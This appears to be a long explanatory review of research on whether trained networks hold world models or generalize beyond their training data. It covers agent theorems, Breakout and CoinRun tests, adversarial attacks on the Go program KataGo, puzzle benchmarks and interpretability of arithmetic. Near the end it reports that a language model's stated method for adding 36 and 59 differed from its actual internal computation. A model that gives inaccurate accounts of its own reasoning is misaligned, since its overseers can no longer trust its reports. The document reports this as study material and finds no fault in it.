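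The proof makes the theorem less surprising than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the agent does well on goals that effectively test its knowledge of the environment's probabilities, and an agent could hardly do that without information about them. Richens and colleagues correctly point out that the proof needs only a small set of simple either-or goals, not all goals of the given depth. But these goals are odd, because they involve conditions such as getting through a door at most six times out of ten, which people don't ask of robots.

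### Why immediate goals are not enough

The paper's second theorem is about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their next action. A perfect myopic agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the states it wants, but not how likely. In a building where all actions had the same effect, every choice would be optimal, whether the door opened 1% or 99% of the time. An observer therefore couldn't learn anything definite about P from the agent's choices, and the only error bound that always holds is 1, the largest possible error in a probability.

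A single long-term goal would not be enough either, at least for an agent that responds only to its current state. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ ways to assign an action to each state. Knowing which is best gives at most about 46 bits of information, but the environment has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 20). The agent needs many goals before its choices can contain enough information to specify these probabilities.

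This gives the contrast between reflexes and general agency a definite meaning. With frozen weights, a myopic agent and a general one are both fixed functions, as reading 1 says, but they differ in how much we can learn about the environment from the function. In Darwiche's balloon example, an agent that reliably achieved long goals involving pinching the balloon would have to encode the effects of pinching, even if it were a neural network with no built-in model. The theorem covers only actions the agent can take, so if the agent cannot pinch the balloon, the theorem gives no reason to think it encodes what pinching would do.

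People often cite the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) for a similar conclusion, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator takes a definite action in each state. Conant and Ashby count this assignment of actions to states as a model, but by that definition a regulator that did the same thing in every state would also be a model.

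### The experiment

To test their procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents on records of random movement at each record length, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simpler kind of bet than the one in the proof. With bets of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

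None of the agents met the theorem's condition, because at every depth they failed some goals completely. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem gave no guarantee. Their average failure rate was much lower. When the team measured an agent's competence by the depth n it could handle at a given average failure rate, the error fell roughly as 1/√n, similar to the theorem's scaling for agents that meet its condition.

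This is good evidence that the extraction procedure works even when agents perform unevenly. It doesn't show that networks trained without a world model acquire one, because these agents had one from the start. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with those estimates. The procedure recovered them from the agent's behaviour, without access to the estimates themselves. Testing whether an agent with no explicit model, such as DQN, contains recoverable probabilities would require running the procedure on that kind of agent.

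### What the theorem leaves open

In the theorem's sense, an agent "encodes" a model if someone can recover the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say this does not establish that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A table with the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, just as a program that plans would. Such a table is impossible in practice, as it was for the slot-machine player, but the theorem does not exclude it. Probing a network's internal activity is a more direct way to find out whether it computes with a model.

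The theorem also assumes general competence and does not explain how an agent could acquire it. Critics who hold reading 2, that networks fail away from their training distribution, can accept the proof and still deny that any network satisfies its condition. The proof has no bearing on reading 3, that networks cannot acquire new strategies after training. The environment in the proof never changes, so the agent could have learned everything it knows about that environment during training.

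Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Since a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, they see less reason to avoid building one in explicitly. But they also point out that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, and possibly much harder. If the environment is too complex or unpredictable to model, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at goals that take many steps. Critics could use this point too, since the real world is in many respects too complex and unpredictable to model.

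### Uneven and random agents

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that a single limit on the failure rate holds for all goals, since real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that an imperfect agent that decides using only its goal and current state will exceed any such limit below 1 on some deep enough goal. This is because small shortfalls multiply over repeated steps. An agent with 95% of the best possible chance at one step has only about 8% of the best possible chance of doing it fifty times in a row.

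Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. An agent that shops on websites might have an accurate model of logging in, on which everything else depends, and a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. For δ below 0.5, their bound on the error for a single transition is

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

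They present this bound as an improvement because its first term shrinks as 1/n, while the general bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks as 1/√n. The new bound is tighter at moderate depths, but its second term does not shrink with depth. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that term stays at about 0.031, so the older bound is better at great enough depths. Their procedure for certifying a transition also needs the true probability as an input, so engineers could use it only to check an agent's model of transitions whose probabilities they already know.

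*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also relaxes the condition, by assuming only that the agent's average failure rate over the betting goals is low. This is closer to how the agents in the experiment behaved. The average error of the recovered model then has a part that shrinks as 1/√n and a part proportional to the average failure rate. The result also covers agents that choose at random between actions, as many agents trained by reinforcement learning do.

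*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the worst-case condition but also allows random choices, provided δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between green and red would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, so a robot with δ = 1/2 might have no information about the door.

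Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. For example, the agent can choose between betting that it will get through the door on a single push and betting that it will fail several times in a row. If P = 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343 and the chance of four is 0.240. A perfect agent therefore bets on three failures over one success, but on one success over four failures. These two choices show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

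### Agents that cannot see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent always sees the true state. Cifuentes removes this assumption and gets the same error bound, even when all states look alike to the agent. This is possible because an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times. Only the first choice, between the buttons, requires any information about P.

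This extension covers less than it seems to, because its goals are still about true states, and an agent could achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals are about what the agent observes. Where everything looks the same, all agents do equally well at such goals, so we can't learn anything from their choices. The result might also fail if agents had to be quick, because moving randomly would no longer be the best way to reach the door. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* assumes that the environment can be reset, so the agent can be probed repeatedly from the same history. It concludes instead that, with resets, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

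Nayebi shows what an agent must remember when it can observe only part of its environment. Suppose the robot is looking at a closed door and has to bet on whether it will open. In one history, the robot earlier saw someone lock the door, and the chance of it opening is 10%. In another, it saw someone unlock the door, and the chance is 90%. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, and it will be right half the time, averaged over the two histories. The best possible agent would be right 90% of the time, so the robot's failure rate is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. An agent with a low failure rate on such pairs of histories must distinguish between them in its memory.

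Yes-or-no bets of this kind show only whether the agent's choices fit a probability above or below one half. When the agent cannot see the full state, Nayebi recovers the probability itself by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varying those odds. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task they face and see only their own history. Whatever such an agent has found out about its task must be in its memory.

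These results on memory come closer to reading 3 than the original theorem does, because memory can change after the weights are frozen. But they only require the agent's memory to distinguish between the situations the agent may be in. The agent could still have learned the right response to each situation entirely during training.

### New goals and changed environments

In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about changes to the environment instead of new goals. They showed that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, including which variables influence which.

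Richens and colleagues compare the two results using a state with two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y. An agent only needs to know how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action to pursue any goal in this environment. Those probabilities are almost always compatible with Y influencing X instead, as in the earlier coin example. The direction of influence matters when someone changes the environment by fixing the value of X from outside.

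Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The critics' examples of real intelligence mostly require this kind of adaptation. A chess player whose opponent suggests a new rule and a traveller who meets a blocked road both have the same goals as before, but their environment has changed. An agent could satisfy every condition of the 2025 theorem and still fail in both situations.

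## Tests that change the task slightly after training

Researchers train a system, or take an existing one, then change its task in a way that would hardly trouble a person and measure how far its score falls. A large fall supports reading 2, the claim that a trained network works only near its training distribution. Chollet's idea of local generalization also predicts such a fall. Ideally, the test compares the system's scores on the original and altered tasks and includes scores for people, but several well-known studies leave one of these out.

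### Breakout with a higher paddle

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) at the artificial intelligence company Vicarious tested whether an agent that had learned Breakout could play slightly different versions of it. The agent used A3C, a reinforcement learning method which, like DQN, trains a network to turn the picture on the screen into a move. It trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game and then played the altered versions with its weights frozen.

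The team compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and works backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. It isn't a neural network of the usual kind. Because the Schema Network receives a list of objects instead of raw pixels, the team also trained a version of the A3C agent that received information about the objects. The table gives average scores per game.

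| Version of Breakout | A3C, pixels only | A3C, pixels and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that keeps moving | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Vicarious described the behaviour of such agents as "simply stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues" in its post about the work, *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017). This is almost the same as the critics' original claim.

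The Breakout table leaves out the most important number, the A3C agent's score on the standard game, which the company's post describes only as expert. The post does give a full comparison for Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens from behind bunkers. The A3C agent scored 44.2 out of a possible 50 on the original game, close to the Schema Network's 46.5. When the team raised the bunkers by 3%, the A3C agent's score fell by about a fifth, to 34.5, while the Schema Network's fell only to 45.4. With a single alien left on the screen, the A3C agent scored 6.9, slightly below the 7.5 for random moves.

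The A3C agent was trained with the paddle at only one height, so a rule that worked only in that row of pixels would have done as well in training as "keep the paddle under the ball." The Schema Network did not have to learn that its rules carry over to other heights, because its designers made every rule apply at all positions on the screen. The experiment is good evidence that this built-in assumption helps, but weaker evidence that a network couldn't learn the same thing from more varied training.

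### More levels, smaller gap

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) directly measured the effect of more varied training. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the supply is almost unlimited. The team trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, then tested them on levels that none of them had seen. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by agents with two kinds of network, the second deeper than the first.

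| Levels in training | Basic network: training levels | Basic network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels did about 33 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, whether they used the basic network or the deeper one. With 16,000 training levels, the gap was 1.7 points for the basic network and 0.3 for the deeper one. The gap also shrank in mazes, but this took more training examples. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, while agents trained on 128,000 solved 99% of both.

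Reading 2 is therefore true in a strong sense of the agent trained on 100 levels, since it failed on a third of the new levels of the same game. For the agents trained on many levels, Reading 2 could hold only for larger changes. CoinRun did not test those, because the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. The coin was at the far right of every level, so an agent that had learned to run right and avoid obstacles would have scored as well as one that had learned to fetch the coin, and only levels with the coin somewhere else could have distinguished them.

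### A weak opponent for a superhuman Go program

More practice doesn't always produce more variety. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing a huge number of games against itself and plays far better than any human. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

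The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but even amateurs could beat it.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but still predicts with high confidence that it will win, even many moves after its position has become hopeless. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without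 a computer's help.

The rules of Go stayed the same, but the new opponent led the game into positions that KataGo had rarely or never met while playing itself. Chollet exempts systems that search from his criticism, yet the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. This search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges rings, examining more positions may not expose the error in time.

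Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three ways to repair the weakness.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defense, which was to start a small share of the training games from positions with rings. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary. But a new version of the adversary, trained further, beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games. The developer then added examples of the new attack to the training games, but another version of the adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

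The team then ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary learned to beat the latest KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. The new attack also used a ring, but its size and shape differed in ways that a human player could easily handle. KataGo seems to have learned to deal with particular kinds of ring rather than the general idea, which is simple enough to explain to a beginner.

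The third repair was to change the type of network. KataGo and the other programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt, all used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent that shares all of a program's blind spots will never exploit them. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a comparable program without self-play.

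The Breakout agent failed when the paddle was moved, and the strongest Go program lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat. All the agents in these studies learned by reinforcement learning, so people who consider only supervised learning to be mapping would say they had already gone beyond it. But if all of an agent's experience comes from one screen layout or one opponent, it can still learn something that works only with that layout or opponent.

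### Word problems and puzzles for language models

Language models train on far more varied material than any game-playing agent, so it is harder to know what lies outside their training distribution. A common test is to take questions that a model answers well and change details that shouldn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates that a program could fill with other names and numbers. The models' scores varied between versions of the same problems and tended to fall when the numbers changed.

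The largest drops in accuracy came from adding a sentence that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Additions like this reduced accuracy by up to 65%, although the drop was much smaller for the stronger models.

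The drops in score after the two kinds of change may have different causes. The original problems had been public for years, so models might have seen some of them with their answers. That could have inflated scores on the originals and so explain the drop when the numbers changed. Memorized answers are less likely to explain the mistake on the kiwi problem, because it was a specific error in reasoning. But school problems rarely contain useless numbers, and some people would probably subtract the five as well. Without people's scores on the same questions, we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to the models.

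Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, changed the size of puzzles instead of their wording. They compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with their standard counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones.

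A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), soon appeared. Its human author credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The objection is decisive for those puzzles, because failing to solve an impossible puzzle is no evidence about a model's reasoning.

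The reply also argues that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a very long answer. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Such long answers can exceed a model's output limit, and they leave many chances for mistakes. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It would write a flawless solution 97% of the time with five discs, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. Its accuracy would appear to collapse even though it understood the puzzle equally well at every size. The reply therefore recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves.

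The length of the answers can't explain every failure, however. One reasoning model solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the model's training data probably included few of them. That would be an instance of reading 2. River crossings could also be harder because the player has to search for each move, while the Tower of Hanoi has a short procedure that always works. The reply also warns that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty.

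These scores come from models from 2024 and early 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced. A high score for a newer model on the same questions would not prove that it can handle altered problems, because the questions and discussion of them are public and may be in its training data. Testing a current model this way requires new alterations, along with its score on the unaltered problems for comparison.

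### Good predictions of orbits, poor predictions of forces

The altered tasks so far have required the same kind of answer as the original. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested whether a network could use what it had learned to answer a different question about the same subject. Their example comes from the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems.

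The team simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. The team then tested whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's mechanics.

A smaller example from the same paper illustrates their test. Someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and each step is "left", "right" or "stay". The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. To test whether a network had learned to keep track of the position, the team gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and continued training the network on a few labelled sequences (fine-tuning). They repeated this with many different sets of labels. If the network relies on position, it should always give the same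 label to two sequences that end in the same place, and often give different labels to two that end in different places.

For the planets, the procedure was as follows.

1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its state, which in Newton's mechanics consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities.
2. Create 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. In each dataset, the correct output is a different random formula applied to the state.
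3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their outputs.
5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar outputs and orbits in different states get different ones, and compare the result with a simple model that receives the true state directly.

Many formulas could fit 100 examples, so the procedure examines how the network fills the gaps between them (its inductive bias) instead of counting correct answers. The orbit network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones, so it wasn't filling the gaps based on the Newtonian state.

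The team also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, but its predictions were poor. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different law in the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of the simple model that received the true state.

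In the main simulation, planets are so light that their mass has almost no effect on their path, so nobody could calculate the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the force test by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is in principle enough to work out the missing constant. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the result was no better.

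In a small additional trial, researchers gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force on it at 10 of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and asked for the missing ones. Multiplying any known outcome by the squared distance gives nearly the same number, so a model could have used that number to calculate the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law of gravitation was certainly in the models' training data, so their failure was in recognizing that it applied.

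The team found a clue to what networks learn instead in the board game Othello, where players take turns placing discs. They trained networks on records of games and then fine-tuned them to draw the current board. The boards they drew often contained mistakes but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had kept what they needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. Training on game records still helped with other tasks, even though the transformer scored poorly on the test of inductive bias. After fine-tuning on a large set of games, it could tell which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training.

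### Was it the network or the set-up?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were no more alike to the network than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which intervals were close together. A network that represents distance inaccurately can hardly calculate a force that depends on it.

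They therefore trained new networks on plain numbers. They added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes, and varied how many past positions each network could see. To find out what the networks had learned, they used linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. A score of 1 means a perfect estimate. Networks that saw 100 positions arrived at something like Kepler's solution, and the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with a score of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. Networks of the same kind that saw only two positions arrived at something like Newton's solution, with a score of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

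A little algebra makes this less mysterious. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only the current and previous positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and this gave more accurate long-range predictions. The training task therefore didn't favor Newton's method.

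Liu and colleagues have shown that the original failure is not inherent to transformers, but not that their network would pass the original test. All their planets orbit the same sun, whereas the suns in Vafa and colleagues' data differ in mass, and two positions are not enough to reveal a sun's mass. Liu and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their network on new questions, and a probe can find the force inside a network that wouldn't use it in another task.

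Both experiments fit the earlier point that achieving one goal takes much less knowledge than achieving many. Predicting the next position is one goal, and a network can achieve it across millions of solar systems without learning anything as general as Newton's law. Reading 2 therefore needs to distinguish new inputs from new tasks, which its usual wording does not do. The orbit network handled solar systems it had never seen but did badly on a new task that used the same inputs.

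### Known words in new combinations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni have spent years testing whether networks can combine familiar words in new ways, and their results changed when they changed the training. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), they taught recurrent networks to translate simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. The networks were more than 99% accurate on commands randomly left out of training. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run and look left". A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can also carry out "jump twice". At best, the networks got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right.

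Five years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small tasks in which the meanings of words changed from one task to the next. The input for each task included a few examples. In one task, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "do it three times", so the right response to "dax fep" was three red circles. The network could succeed only by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them, because meanings memorized from one task could be wrong in the next.

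With its weights frozen, the trained network did about as well on new tasks of this kind as people, who got roughly four-fifths of the answers right. Lake and Baroni also applied the method to the commands from 2018, and the network got fewer than 1% of the new "jump" commands wrong. A transformer with the same architecture but ordinary training made many times more errors, so the improvement came from the training.

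This is good evidence against the view that neural networks cannot recombine what they have learned. It also counts against Chollet's stronger claim that they cannot do so once training is over, since the network had to combine meanings that first appeared in its input. But the improvement was narrow. Training on changing word meanings prepared the network for new word meanings, but it still failed on commands that required a longer sequence of actions than any in its training, and on sentence structures it had not been trained on.

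Altering a task after training tests how far a system generalizes, and can refute a claim that it has learned a general rule. A failure doesn't show whether the architecture or the training caused it. To find out, researchers have to hold one constant and vary the other. Tseng and colleagues changed the architecture of a Go program, but the weakness remained. When Cobbe and colleagues increased the number of training levels, most of the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels disappeared. Lake and Baroni enabled a network to combine words by changing the stream of tasks it was trained on.

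## Looking inside trained networks for stored answers or computation

A network that has memorized its answers can give the same outputs on familiar inputs as one that works them out. To tell the two apart, researchers study a network's internal activity, which is the numbers its units produce while processing an input. They ask what information this activity contains and whether the network uses it.

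### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to estimate some quantity from a network's activity. For example, a probe could take the activity of one layer in a chess-playing network and estimate whether a knight is on a certain square. Most probes are linear, like those Liu and colleagues used on their orbit networks.

A successful probe is weak evidence by itself that a network computed a result, because the probe may have computed it instead. For example, a network might hold two input numbers, a and b, in separate units. A linear probe that gives both units a weight of 1 will return a + b, even if the network never adds them. Researchers can guard against this by training a similar probe on the network's raw input. If that probe does much worse than the one trained on the network's internal activity, the network has probably done part of the computation.

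Even then, the network may not use the result. Researchers test for this with an intervention, in which they change the network's activity and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. They can replace a unit's output with its average, add a pattern that stands for "knight on this square", or copy activity from a different input. Any large disturbance may change what a network does, so a good experiment also tries random changes of the same size.

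### Adding with carries

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet uses addition to argue that networks cannot learn exact procedures. He says a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums written out digit by digit will become very accurate but still make regular mistakes, because it interpolates between sums it has seen. He puts the accuracy of state-of-the-art language models at about 70% when they do not run code. He thinks a chain of continuous transformations is very poorly suited to step-by-step ideas such as carrying.

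*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) studies small transformers trained on almost exactly this task. Sums are difficult when a carry passes through several columns. In 44444 + 55556 = 100000, the transformer has to write the leading 1 first, although that digit depends on the last column. An earlier one-layer network fits Chollet's description well. It got about 99% of five-digit sums right but could not pass a carry through three or more columns, so it failed on 77778 + 22222.

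With two layers, accuracy rose above 99.999%. The researchers traced the method to 36 components of the network. In outline, it works like this:

1. Sort each column by its two digits. If they add up to 10 or more, the column carries. If they add up to 8 or less, it does not. If they add up to exactly 9, it carries only if it receives a carry from the right.
2. Work from right to left and settle the undecided columns.
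3. For each digit of the answer, add the column's two digits and any carry from the right, and keep the last digit of the result.

In 44444 + 55556, the last column adds up to 10 and carries. The other four columns each add up to 9, so each of them carries in turn, and the answer starts with 1. To check this account, the researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its average and recorded which kinds of sums the network then got wrong. They found the same method in all fifteen two-layer networks they trained to add longer numbers, up to 15 digits.

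The five-digit network could not have stored all the answers, because it trained on fewer than two million of the ten billion possible questions, or about one in 5,000. It did store a smaller table that sorts pairs of digits into the three types, and it combined the entries by a general procedure.

This is strong evidence against Chollet's explanation, but it does not refute everything he says about addition. The researchers added rare cases to the training data, and without them the hardest sums might have been too scarce to learn from. Each network also handled only numbers of a fixed length, whereas a child who learns to carry can add numbers of any length.

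### Addition as rotation

The change from memorizing to computing is easier to see in modular addition. It works like a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

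The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on questions it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

By then, the network was adding angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents the numbers a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles, wa and wb, where w is the angle for one hour. It then combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

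cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

On a single clock with 113 hours, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998. The network separates them more widely by using five clocks at once, on which one hour is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. If the five clocks counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

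Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the error on unseen questions fell to about a fifth of what it had been, so the formula carried out the network's computation more accurately than the network did.

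They also tracked how the method developed during training. The network first memorized the training answers, then gradually built up the rotation method alongside them. The jump in accuracy came later, as a standard penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. For a time, the network therefore contained both stored answers and a general method, and its outputs on the training questions were correct throughout.

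Sines and cosines are smooth functions, so Chollet's description of a network as a chain of continuous transformations holds here. But his inference that such a chain can only interpolate fails, because rotating a circle is a continuous transformation and it gives exact answers to a problem about whole numbers. However, the network was trained on only 113 numbers, and the test questions were new pairs of those same numbers.

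Multiplication on the same kind of clock looked less orderly at first, because networks that had learned it seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this appearance to the method of analysis. The networks turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 and 6 are the second and third powers of 3, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 is one full turn plus 5. Using a transform suited to multiplication, the researchers again found only a few frequencies. Failing to find a method inside a network is thus weak evidence that it has none. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the rotation method in an image generator that received its numbers as pictures,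 so the method is not limited to transformers trained on symbols.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in such a model usually take part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model. It uses 30 million features that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as "a number ending in 6". The researchers traced which features influenced which others and tested the results by intervening in the real model.

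For 36 + 59, the model follows two main paths at the same time.

- On the rough path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is about 92".
- On the exact path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 5. If the estimate were 101, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, and the model would be wrong by 10.

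When the team asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The team found no such steps in the model. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it memorizes or computes.

The feature for "6 + 9" was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year, and 36 + 1959 is 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model used the same small table of digit sums in very different kinds of text.

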